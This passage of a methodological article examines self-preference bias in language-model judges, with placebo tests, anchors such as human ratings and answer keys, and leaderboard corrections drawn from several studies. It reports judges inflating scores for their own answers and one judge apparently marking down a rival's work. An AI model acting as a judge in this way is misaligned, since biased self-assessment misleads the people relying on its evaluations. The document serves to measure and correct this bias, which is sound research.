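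In Anand's study, nine judges scored 42 systems, made by giving each of 14 models three different prompts. Anand estimated that self-preference explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of the variance in judges' lasting preferences for particular systems. The share had to be small because at most three of the 42 systems could come from a judge's own model. Still, the result shows that judges have many lasting preferences unrelated to their own authorship, and any of these can distort a premium.

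Running the same judge on the same answers again doesn't remove these preferences either. It reduces only the variation between runs, and caching can hide even that variation. Anand initially found that 99.8% of repeated requests returned an identical reply because the service delivering the models was caching responses, which made the judges appear perfectly consistent.

### A placebo test

To test whether a premium is larger than a judge's ordinary tastes would explain, one can apply the same calculation where self-preference is impossible. In this placebo test, one removes a judge's score for a rival from the table of means, predicts it from the other off-diagonal scores, and subtracts the prediction from the actual score. The difference is a false premium. If real premiums are no larger than these false ones, the table gives little reason to think that judges treat their own work differently.

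Fitting the additive model once is enough to compute all the false premiums. Each one is an off-diagonal residual (the actual score minus the fitted score) multiplied by n(n − 1)/(n² − 3n + 1). For five models, the multiplier is 20/11, or about 1.82.

A formal test uses the size of the off-diagonal residuals to estimate the error in one cell. There are n(n − 1) off-diagonal means, and without the premiums the model has 2n − 1 unknowns. That leaves n² − 3n + 1 degrees of freedom. The estimated standard deviation of a cell's error, s, is the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by this number. Then:

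*standard error of one premium* = s × √((n² − n − 1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)))

*standard error of the mean premium* = s / √(n − 1)

A panel of four judges has 5 degrees of freedom, so a premium must exceed about 3.5 times s to be significant at the 5% level, before any correction for multiple testing. A panel of eight has 41, which lowers the threshold to about 2.3 times s. This drop is a stronger reason to add judges than the modest gain in precision that they bring when s is already known.

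For example, Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench table has five models, which leaves 11 degrees of freedom for the test. The residuals give s = 0.47, so each premium has a standard error of 0.60. If question noise were the only source of error and every cell were as precise as those in Qwen's row, the standard error would be about 0.10.

Only Qwen's premium of 1.69 passes the test by itself, with a p-value of about 0.016, and the Holm correction raises that to about 0.08. GPT-5.2's premium of 0.80 looks ordinary, because four of the 20 false premiums are larger in absolute value. The largest false premium is Llama's for Qwen's answers, at 1.70, so by this measure Llama overrates Qwen's answers marginally more than Qwen does.

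The false premiums also vary with how widely each judge spreads its scores. Llama and Qwen, which have flat scales, overrate each other's weak answers, while Gemini and Claude, which spread their scores widely, underrate Qwen's. Fitting a separate slope for each judge reduces s from 0.47 to 0.10, although the degrees of freedom fall from 11 to 7. Most of the judges' apparent preferences for particular authors came from differences in how they used the scale.

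Separate slopes also remove most of Qwen's premium but leave GPT-5.2's at 0.72, which is now roughly four to five times its standard error and remains significant after the Holm correction. The evidence of self-preference in this panel is therefore strongest for GPT-5.2, which looked unremarkable in the simpler test. But this evidence comes from one small table and a slope model chosen after the simpler model fitted badly, so it needs confirming on new questions and with other judges.

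Related judges can also distort the placebo test. If two models from the same family favour each other's work, their scores for each other increase s and make real premiums harder to detect. The fit should exclude those cells, as a leave-family-out baseline does, and the degrees of freedom should fall by one for each cell removed.

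## Checking the premium against an outside measure of quality

A significant premium shows that a judge scores its own work higher than the rest of the panel's scores predict, but not whether the judge or the panel is wrong. The same score table can have three explanations. The judge may have recognised merit that the others missed. It may overlook the same mistakes when judging that it made when writing. Or it may be unable to assess the task and give every answer a middling score, which is too generous to its own answers if they are weak.

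Adding more LLM judges can't settle the matter, because they share the biases already described. Contreras found another shared bias. LLM judges' ratings of models' behaviour tended to match the models' own questionnaire answers about themselves, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not.

An **outside anchor** is a measure of quality that doesn't come from the panel, such as human ratings or an answer key. Let Qⱼ be author j's quality effect according to the anchor, on the panel's scale and summing to zero across authors. The panel then overrates author j by uⱼ = qⱼ − Qⱼ. Judge i's score for its own work exceeds the anchor's value by μ + aᵢ + uᵢ + pᵢ. Its scores for its rivals exceed theirs by an average of μ + aᵢ − uᵢ/(n − 1), because the uⱼ also sum to zero. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

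*anchored premium of i* = pᵢ + uᵢ × n/(n − 1)

Judge C in the four-model example has a panel premium of 0.9. If human readers rate C's answers 0.675 points higher than the panel does, the anchored premium is 0.9 − 0.675 × 4/3 = 0, and C's high scores for its own work were justified. If the readers agree with the panel, the anchored premium stays at 0.9. If they rate C's answers 0.3 points lower than the panel does, it rises to 0.9 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 1.3.

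### Human ratings

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human ratings as the anchor. Their regression predicts the score that judge i gives an answer on one criterion:

*score* = α + δᵢ + βᵢ × *human score* + γᵢ (if judge i wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative of judge i wrote it) + η + *noise*

- α is a constant, and δᵢ is how severe or generous the judge is in general.
- βᵢ is the judge's scale slope, measured against the human scores.
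- γᵢ is the self-bias, the extra credit that the judge gives its own answers over equally good answers by unrelated models.
- λ is the family bias, the extra credit for answers by other models in the judge's family. The judge's own answers don't count here, so the two biases stay separate.
- η adjusts for the criterion, since some criteria attract higher marks than others.

Suppose a judge has a slope of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25, and the other terms are zero. It gives 0.40 to another model's answer with a human score of 0.5, and 0.65 to its own answer with the same human score. If every slope were 1 and there were no family term, γᵢ would be the anchored premium.

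The study used 596 prompts, made up of 396 questions or instructions and 200 news articles to summarise. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families produced 5,364 answers and judged them. Three trained people also rated every answer on criteria such as helpfulness and factual correctness, and the average of their ratings served as the human score.

As reported earlier, the study found positive self-bias in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and negative self-bias in Llama 3 8B. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other members of their families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small in absolute terms, with self-bias of about 0.02 and most mean scores between 0.90 and 1.0. But if the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only 0.02, a biased judge could reverse their order.

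Random error in the human ratings can distort such small estimates. It flattens the fitted slope, so the regression removes only part of the difference in quality and the rest leaks into the self-bias:

*leaked quality in the self-bias* ≈ βᵢ × (1 − r) × *quality lead of the judge's own answers*

Here r is the reliability of the human scores, the share of their variance that reflects real quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues report that all three raters agreed 81% of the time, but most answers received high marks, which makes chance agreement likely. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, averaged only 0.28. Treating that as the reliability of one rater gives an r of about 0.54 for the average of three. A judge with a slope of 1 whose answers are really 0.04 better than its rivals' would then appear to have a self-bias of about 0.02 even if it did not favour itself.

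The leak raises the estimates for strong authors and lowers them for weak ones, which roughly matches the results, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, also had a positive self-bias. Llama 3 8B's negative bias came largely from faithfulness to the source, a criterion on which the human raters saw hardly any difference between the models, so there was little difference in quality to leak into the estimate. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed the weakest models' answers, every self-bias shrank slightly, but those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant. But the paper's intervals don't account for the dependence between scores on the same prompt, so they are probably too narrow.

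Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out another problem, which better ratings would not solve. The regression assumes that judges and people have the same tastes, apart from self-bias. If a judge likes long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, the regression will count that taste as self-bias. If the judge writes short answers, the same taste can hide a real self-bias. The researchers tested for this by adding a separate length term for each judge, and the estimates hardly changed. Other tastes are harder to list in advance, but one candidate is a taste for predictable text, which accounted for much of the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured.

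Spiliopoulou and colleagues also checked the panel method itself. They set aside one model family at a time, removed its answers, and tested the remaining models using the average scores from that family's judges in place of human ratings. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves, and Llama 3 8B still underrated itself, so the outside judges led to much the same conclusions as people did. This supports using unrelated judges as a baseline when human ratings are unavailable, at least for ordinary questions and summaries.

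### Verdicts from outside models

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues measure quality with three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) instead of people. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the outside models give them.

The pairwise format has already cancelled leniency, so the subtraction only has to remove quality. Applying the same subtraction to absolute scores would give the own-versus-peers gap, which still includes leniency.

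A DBG score depends on how closely matched the answers are, as well as on the judge's bias. Chen and colleagues model the probability that judge A prefers its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is that answer's lead in quality and b is the judge's bias. The logistic function σ turns log-odds into probabilities. The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). With a bias of 0.4, that is about 10 percentage points for evenly matched answers (δ = 0). It is under 4 points when the judge's own answer is clearly better (δ = 2), because that answer would win most comparisons without the bias.

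This affects the study's own comparisons. When Qwen2.5-32B judged its answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, it gave itself a win rate of 62.8%, while the outside models gave it 60.2%, for a DBG score of 2.6 points. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave itself 93.0% against an outside rate of 92.4%, for a DBG score of 0.6 points. In log-odds, the two biases are almost the same, at about 0.11 and 0.09.

Like the flat judges discussed earlier, a judge that votes at random seems to favour its own weak answers. If those answers deserve to win 8% of the time and the judge picks them 50% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points, even though it has no self-preference. The smallest judge in the study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models favour themselves less, but much of the difference may arise because larger models are better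 judges.

To check the gold judgments, people compared two Llama models' answers to 100 instructions. They agreed with the outside models on 74, and the overall win rates were close (63% from the people and 66% from the models). But because they disagreed on the other 26, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. The check supports the large DBG scores but can't confirm those of 2 or 3 points.

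Style appears to account for part of the preference. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same attractive style, the DBG score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version.

### Questions with checkable answers

An answer key avoids both human noise and shared tastes. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The main analysis uses only the questions on which one of the two answers was right and the other wrong, and calculates two figures:

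- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of a judge's votes for itself that went to a correct answer.
- The harmful self-preference propensity is how often a judge prefers its own answer when its own is the wrong one.

The 97% and 86% reported earlier for Qwen2.5-72B in competition mathematics are its legitimate ratio and harmful propensity. Both can be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a strong model's own answer is the right one on 96 of 100 such questions. If it always voted for itself without reading anything, its legitimate ratio would be 96% and its harmful propensity 100%. Qwen's figures are not far from these. A high legitimate ratio is therefore mainly evidence that the model is good at mathematics, and only weak evidence that it judges fairly.

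The harmful propensity is more informative because it covers only the cases where the judge should prefer the other answer. It was higher for models that were more accurate on the task, especially in mathematics and on the knowledge questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that capable models are more confident in their answers even when those answers are wrong. On the knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 52% of all its comparisons, but in 73% of those where its answer was the wrong one.

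Even so, a judge that votes for its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favouring its own work. A model that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will write 54 and then mark it as correct, and it would also mark another model's 54 as correct. The answer key shows that the answer didn't deserve the vote, but not whether the judge repeated its mistake or preferred its own work. It also can't rank two correct answers or two essays.

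### The judge's own mistakes and other models' mistakes

Roytburg and colleagues separate these explanations with the swap described earlier, in which another model's worse answer takes the place of the judge's own. In this control, which they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline, the judge compares each of the two answers with the same better answer from a reference model. The self-preference that remains is:

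*surplus* = *probability of voting for its own worse answer* − *probability of voting for another model's worse answer*

A judge that votes at random votes for both about equally often, so its surplus is close to zero. Roytburg and colleagues average the surplus over all matched cases and test whether it is above zero. The rates in the middle two columns are average vote probabilities:

| Judge and test | Its own worse answers | Other models' worse answers | Surplus (points) |
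|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The first row supports the suspicion about the smallest judge in *Beyond the Surface*. On that study's data, with the same rival model, Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for inferior answers half the time whoever had written them, so its DBG score of 41.7 points reflects an inability to judge. By contrast, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong mathematics answers far more often than for other models' wrong answers, although this result rests on only 20 cases. Its rate of 54.1% is lower than the 86% above, perhaps because the rerun averages vote probabilities across cases instead of counting verdicts separately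 for each opponent.

The control changes which judges look most biased. Before the control, Llama 3.1 8B had one of the highest rates of voting for its own worse answers on general instructions, but its surplus after the control was one of the smallest. In programming, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates but the largest surplus.

Over 37,448 queries, 51% of the findings stayed statistically significant, but they were unevenly spread across tasks. A significant surplus remained for seven of eleven judges in each of knowledge questions and programming, but for only two of eleven in mathematics.

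### What the 89.6% figure means

Roytburg and colleagues also report a figure of 89.6%, but their descriptions of it conflict. The introduction to one version of the paper describes it as the average share of measured self-preference that comes from evaluator uncertainty. Their ICML 2026 abstract applies it to "total self-preference probability mass", and the accompanying lay summary describes it as the share of reported instances with no real self-preference. The lay summary can't be right if about half the findings remained significant.

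The paper's results support the first description. For each combination of judge and test, the paper lists the percentage by which the control reduced the original rate. The unweighted average reduction across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries is 89.6%. A negative surplus counts as a reduction of more than 100%, such as Llama 3.2 3B's 167% on the knowledge questions. Capping reductions at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

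The 89.6% figure also doesn't mean that nine tenths of every own-work premium is false. It measures a reduction from the rate at which a judge votes for its own worse answers, and any judge that makes mistakes has a rate above zero. For Llama 3.3 70B on the knowledge questions, the rate fell from 65.4% to a surplus of 23.3 points, a 64% reduction that still leaves a very large bias. The DBG score and the own-work premium start from different quantities, so the 89.6% doesn't apply to them.

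### Wrong answers that are not equally wrong

The control requires both the judge's own answer and the control answer to be worse than the reference, but it doesn't require them to be equally bad. This may explain why GPT-4 appeared biased against its own news summaries. The control summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, which are all newer than GPT-4, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. If the control answers were instead worse than the judge's own, a fair judge would appear to favour its own work.

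Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for mathematics, knowledge questions and programming, using only control answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's. This is also the clearest test for a blind spot. If a judge votes for its own answer only because it judges the result correct, it should vote for the matching answer just as often. For eight of the eleven judges, the surplus was zero or negative. The other three, all among the largest models, had surpluses of 13 points (Llama 3.3 70B), 12 points (Qwen2.5-32B) and 8 points (Qwen2.5-72B), each at least three times its standard error. These three favoured something in their own reasoning or wording, which could still be a preference for a particular style.

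One proposed remedy is to have judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they did this, but Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results after subtracting the control rate. With written reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B's surplus on the knowledge questions fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, but Qwen2.5-14B's surplus in mathematics rose from −2.8 to 18.4. Reasoning may help a judge reject wrong answers in general, including its own, without making it treat its own wrong answers the same as others'.

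### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 general instructions. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers, seeing each pair in both orders.

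The self-preference bias is how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline. The baseline comes from pairs that exclude the judge's work. One answer in each pair is designated the target, and the baseline is how often the judge chose it in both orders. Eight models had a clearly positive bias, nine had a negative one, and three were close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat had a bias of +0.307, choosing its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative bias, −0.229, from 19.3% against 42.2%.

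The baseline that Yang and colleagues subtract is always half the share of rival pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Every rival pair enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target, so a verdict that holds in both orders counts once, whichever answer won. The baseline therefore adjusts for how steady the judge is but contains no information about what the judge prefers, so the formula doesn't support their claim that subtracting it removes general preferences for length and style.

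Suppose a judge always prefers bulleted lists and is the only model that writes them. It will choose its own answer in every pair, and its baseline can't exceed 50%, so its bias will be at least +0.5. But it would choose a bulleted answer by anyone else just as readily. LongCat's bias of +0.307 may reflect a preference for the style it writes in, and Claude's −0.229 may reflect a preference against its own style.

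The baseline also limits how negative a bias can be. DeepSeek-R1's baseline was 10.5%, so its bias of −0.097, though small in absolute terms, is close to the lowest possible value.

Answers matched on noisy scores can still differ in quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, twice the width of the matching band. When a strong author's answer and a weak author's answer receive the same score, the strong author's is more likely to have been underrated. The correlation between the scoring models (0.658) implies that at least a fifth of the average quality difference between two authors remains in their matched pairs. When three experts checked deliberately difficult cases, they agreed with the automatic method 79.8% of the time on whether a pair was equal.

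Yang and colleagues also included a useful test of basic competence. Each judge compared 100 pairs in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other, and had to choose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Seven of the 20 models failed. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of almost exactly zero but was right only 51% of the time, so its low bias is not evidence of fairness. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were also close to chance, at 51% and 55%. Both are reasoning models, and the required single-letter reply may have caused their low scores. Any cross-judging study can easily add such a test, provided that the pairs exclude the judge's own work.

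### Costs and limits of each anchor

Yang and colleagues estimate that human scores for their 2,000 answers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, assuming three raters per answer, two to three minutes per rating and $25 an hour. Running the two scoring models cost $77.81. That figure excludes the judging, which included more than 25,000 pairs containing a judge's own answer, each judged in two orders. At the same rates, the human ratings that Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected would cost about $13,000 to $20,000.

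| Anchor | Main cost | What it can rule out | What can still pass for self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Thousands of dollars for a few thousand answers | The panel undervalues good work | Tastes that people don't share, and quality that leaks through noisy ratings |
| Verdicts from outside models | Model fees | A high win rate comes only from good answers | Random voting, and tastes that the outside models lack |
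| Answer key | Little, but only for tasks with checkable answers | The judge saw merit in an answer that others missed | Blind spots and poor judging |
| Other models' mistakes | Extra judgments for each mistake | Poor judging and, with matching wrong results, blind spots | A taste for the judge's style, and control answers that are worse than its own |
| Equal-quality pairs | Model fees for scoring and many comparisons | Large differences in quality, and unsteady verdicts | Tastes in style, and errors by the scoring models |

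For open-ended work, only human ratings can show that a whole panel of models is wrong. A study needs them for only a sample of answers, because the anchored premium depends on how far the panel overrates each author on average. If the sample has 100 answers from each of eight authors, and the difference between panel and human scores has a standard deviation of 1 point from answer to answer, sampling adds a standard error of about 0.11 points to each anchored premium. At Yang and colleagues' rates, three ratings for each of the 800 answers would cost $2,000 to $3,000. Random rating errors largely cancel in each author's average, so they don't cause quality differences to be counted as part of the premium, whereas they do when a regression fits a slope to individual ratings.

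## Reporting the two numbers and correcting a ranking

A study should report both leniency and the own-work premium for every judge, because they call for different corrections. The four judges in the worked example cover the main combinations:

| Judge | Leniency | Premium | Type | Result if it were the only judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.33 | 0 | Lenient and fair | Right ranking, every score 1.0 too high |
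| B | 0 | 0.6 | Average and self-favouring | B leads A by 1.1 points instead of 0.5 |
| C | −0.67 | 0.9 | Strict and self-favouring | C trails A by 0.1 points instead of 1.0 |
| D | −0.67 | 0 | Strict and fair | Right ranking, every score 0.5 too low |

Judges A and D are both good for ranking, and neither needs to be removed from the panel. Their scores are a problem only when an answer has to reach a fixed mark. With a pass mark of 6.25, A's and B's answers would pass on the panel's fitted scores. Judge A alone would also pass C's, and judge D alone would pass only B's. The remedy is to subtract aᵢ (1.0 for A and −0.5 for D) from all of the judge's scores. This is the right constant, rather than the leniency in the table, because the panel's scale is the average of all four judges.

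If the pass mark has a meaning outside the panel, the constant has to come from answers that people have already marked. In a study of essay grading, Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. At one pass mark, the worst rate of false fails fell from 56% to 10%.

Of B's scores, only the one for its own work needs correction. Researchers can subtract the premium from that cell or leave it out.

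Judge C is the easiest to misread, because its raw gaps look almost neutral and its low marks for everyone can look like rigour. GPT-5.6 Sol in *K-Bench* is a real example.

If another judge grades C's answers while C grades the rest, the substitute's scores must be adjusted for the difference in leniency between the two judges. For example, A gives C's answers 6.5, while C gave A's answers 6.0 and B's 6.5. Without an adjustment, C's below-average work would tie for first place. A is 1.5 points more lenient than C, and subtracting that difference gives 5.0, which is also what C would have given itself without its premium.

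### Keeping or dropping self-scores

A leaderboard built from a cross-judging study can rank authors by their mean score over all the judges. The usual precaution is to drop the self-scores, as *Agents-as-Peers* does. This removes the premium but introduces a different error.

In a complete table with the self-scores kept, every author faces the same n judges. Leniency then affects all the means equally, and only the premium distorts the comparison:

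*mean with self-scores* = μ + qⱼ + pⱼ/n

Without self-scores, every author faces all the judges except itself. A lenient judge's own work is the only work that misses its generous marks, which puts that model at a disadvantage as an author:

*mean without self-scores* = μ + qⱼ − (leniency of j)/n

Keeping the self-scores therefore adds (leniency + premium)/n to an author's mean, with leniency measured against the other judges. Neither mean equals the fitted value μ + qⱼ unless the premium or the leniency happens to be zero. In the example, the three methods give these scores:

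| Author | Self-scores kept | Self-scores dropped | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.50 | 6.17 | 6.50 |
| B | 7.15 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| C | 5.73 | 5.67 | 5.50 |
| D | 5.00 | 5.17 | 5.00 |

A is a better author than C by 1.0 points. With self-scores included, C's premium reduces the measured lead to about 0.8. Dropping self-scores reduces it to 0.5, which is a larger error than the premium caused. In general, dropping self-scores improves the comparison between authors only if premiums vary more from model to model than leniency does.

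Applied to the MT-Bench table of Zhu and colleagues, the choice of method changes the winner:

| Author | Self-scores kept | Self-scores dropped | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.47 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 8.73 | 8.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 8.64 | 8.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.86 | 7.65 | 7.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | 6.91 | 6.79 |

Removing the self-scores drops Gemini from first place to third, because Gemini is the most lenient judge and its own answers no longer benefit from that leniency. Gemini returns to first place in the fitted values, and also in a model with a separate slope for each judge. The top three are still too close to separate, since they span only 0.13 points and, with equal slopes, the difference between two fitted values has a standard error of about 0.34 points.

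The fitted value equals the mean without self-scores plus the author's leniency as a judge divided by n. For A, that is 6.17 + 1.33/4 = 6.5. If the noise in the cells is independent, adding the leniency term raises the standard error by only about 5% in a panel of four and 1% in a panel of eight. Rasch models, such as the one Cong and colleagues fitted to 17 judges, produce corrected values directly.

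The correction hardly matters in a large panel, because it divides each judge's leniency by n. In *Agents-as-Peers*, adjusting for severity barely changed the ranking. Replacing mean scores with Elo ratings changed it much more, and the mean-score and Elo rankings had a correlation of only 0.755. The Elo ratings came from the same scores, converted into 254,195 pairwise comparisons, but they depend on the order in which the comparisons enter the calculation. The choice of rating system is therefore probably worth examining before a severity correction of a few hundredths of a point.

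### Judges that affect their rivals' scores

A judge can still influence its own rank after self-scores are dropped, as *Agents-as-Peers* acknowledges. In a panel of n judges, one that marks every rival down by one point lowers each rival's mean by 1/(n − 1) and leaves its own unchanged. In a panel of four, it gains a third of a point over each rival. The fitted values cancel this advantage because the model treats a uniform markdown as severity.

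Correcting for a judge's general leniency and its self-preference doesn't cancel a markdown aimed at one rival. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with a mean of 8.04 from three judges, one of which was Sol. Subtracting its self-preference premium of 0.80 from the score it gave itself lowers that mean by 0.27 and removes about two thirds of its lead over Claude Opus 5. The other two judges both ranked Opus first, but Sol keeps a small lead because it scored Opus much lower than its general severity predicts. Brueckner and colleagues treat the top of their table as unresolved, which seems right, because no formula can determine from three judges' scores whether Sol's low score for Opus reflects bias or faults that the other two missed.

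Some claims need no correction. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six models try to work out the main idea of a published paper by asking yes-or-no questions. Three of the models also served as judges, scoring the guesses from 1 to 10. One experiment measured how much a model's score improved when it was given a list of possible directions that included the paper's idea. Leaving out the judge from the model's own family changed that improvement by at most 0.08 points. This is reassuring about the improvement, but it is weak evidence that the judges don't favour themselves, because a constant premium would raise a model's scores both with and without the list and so cancel out of the difference.

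### Pulling every judge towards the consensus

UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment), the method that Zhang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, corrects a judge's pairwise choices without estimating leniency or a premium. In ordinary Elo, a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a fixed number called the K-factor controls how many points each result can move. UDA changes both for every comparison:

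1. It converts the two answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and style. It does the same for the answer that the judge itself wrote to the prompt.
2. It measures how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer.
3. From these measurements, a small neural network sets the K-factor and replaces the win and loss with two shares that add up to 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3.

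A judge's vote can count for less when the answer is very similar to its own. The training uses no human labels and adjusts the network so that each judge's ratings move towards the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

Zhang and colleagues trained UDA on 450,000 judgments by ten models, then applied it without retraining to 100 new prompts for which they had human preferences. The spread between judges' ratings of the same model fell from 194 Elo points to 71. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

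However, the plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings. Anyone who already has judgments from all ten models would do better to average them. UDA makes more sense for someone who can run a panel once to train the network and will later rely on a single judge.

The training rewards agreement directly, so the closer agreement is not evidence of accuracy either. When Zhang and colleagues removed every measurement involving the judge's own answer, the spread fell even further, to 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, which is lower than with no correction.

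The method can also make a judge less accurate when it was right to disagree with the panel. Zhang and colleagues support UDA with a simplified model in which each judge moves part of the way towards the panel's average, and prove that the judges' total error can't increase. Suppose three judges' ratings of one author are wrong by 0, +60 and −30 points. Moving each halfway to the average error of +10 changes these to +5, +35 and −10, so the total falls from 90 to 50 and the accurate judge is wrong by only 5. But if the errors are 0, +30 and +90, they become +20, +35 and +65, so the total stays at 120 and the accurate judge is now wrong by 20.

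Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the harm to well-calibrated judges and that UDA may reinforce a bias that most of the panel shares. Subtracting an estimated premium depends on the same panel, but it is a narrower correction because it changes only a judge's score for its own work and leaves its disagreements about other authors unchanged.

### Leniency that changes with the judge's character or version

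Judges can differ greatly in leniency while showing almost no self-preference. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared how language models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A judge's character shifted its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Judges were also no better at recognising the author's character when the author came from their own model family.

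Garg is interested in using models to supervise other models, where the best supervisor may share a base model, and perhaps a character, with the system it checks. Testing such judges only for self-preference would reveal little wrong with them, although replacing one with another would change the scores. Subtracting leniency corrects this shift if a judge's character moves all scores by the same amount, but not if it raises the scores of some kinds of story more than others, because subtracting a constant can't remove a difference in taste.

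Updating a model can change how severely it grades, just as a change of character can. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions and found that severity changed in all five, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point essay scale. If a school had switched judges between two years, its students' results could have appeared to fall by that much. Recalibrating the new judge reduced the false decline to 0.1 points. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays.

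A judge's leniency also depends on how the instructions are worded. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the grading instructions, the judges' order from lenient to strict stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). A published leniency figure therefore applies to one version of a model with one prompt, and may be wrong for the next version.

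### What to publish

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer a general checklist of 45 questions for studies that use LLM judges. It asks for each model's version and access date, the structure of the prompt, how the final score is computed, results that are not aggregated, and known limitations. None of the questions asks whether a judge also wrote some of the answers. A cross-judging study should also publish:

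- The full score table, including the diagonal and the number of scores in each cell. Readers can then calculate both gaps and both corrected figures themselves. Chae and colleagues print such a table.
- The scoring scale and the exact prompt.
- Whether judges could see who wrote each answer, and whether the answers came in random order. In *Agents-as-Peers*, the model whose answers always came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did with shuffled answers.
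- Which judges form the baseline for each premium, and whether that baseline includes authors' scores for their own work.
- Each judge's leniency and premium, with intervals that resample whole questions. The study should state whether leniency is relative to the other judges or to the whole panel.
- The spread of each judge's scores and the share at the highest mark.
- The premiums recalculated with each model family left out.

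Leaving out families can change the main result, as two averages from the medical study by Ansari and colleagues show. Judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places closer to first than the other seven judges did. The two judges in a family together ranked their family's answers 1.27 places closer to first than the six judges from other families did. They caution that the family figure includes each judge's ranks for its own answers. But because every family has two models, the two averages are enough to separate those ranks from the ranks each judge gave the other model in its family.

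Let S be how many places higher a judge ranks its own answers than the six outside judges do, and F the same figure for the answers of its sibling, the other model from the same developer. The family result is the average of the two, so (S + F)/2 = 1.27. In the own-answer result, the sibling is one of the seven judges in the baseline, so S − F/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives S ≈ 1.4 and F ≈ 1.2. Removing siblings from the baseline would therefore raise the average own-answer bias from 1.22 places to about 1.4. Most of that preference also extends to the sibling, so the evidence that judges specially prefer their own answers is much weaker than the figure of 1.22 suggests.
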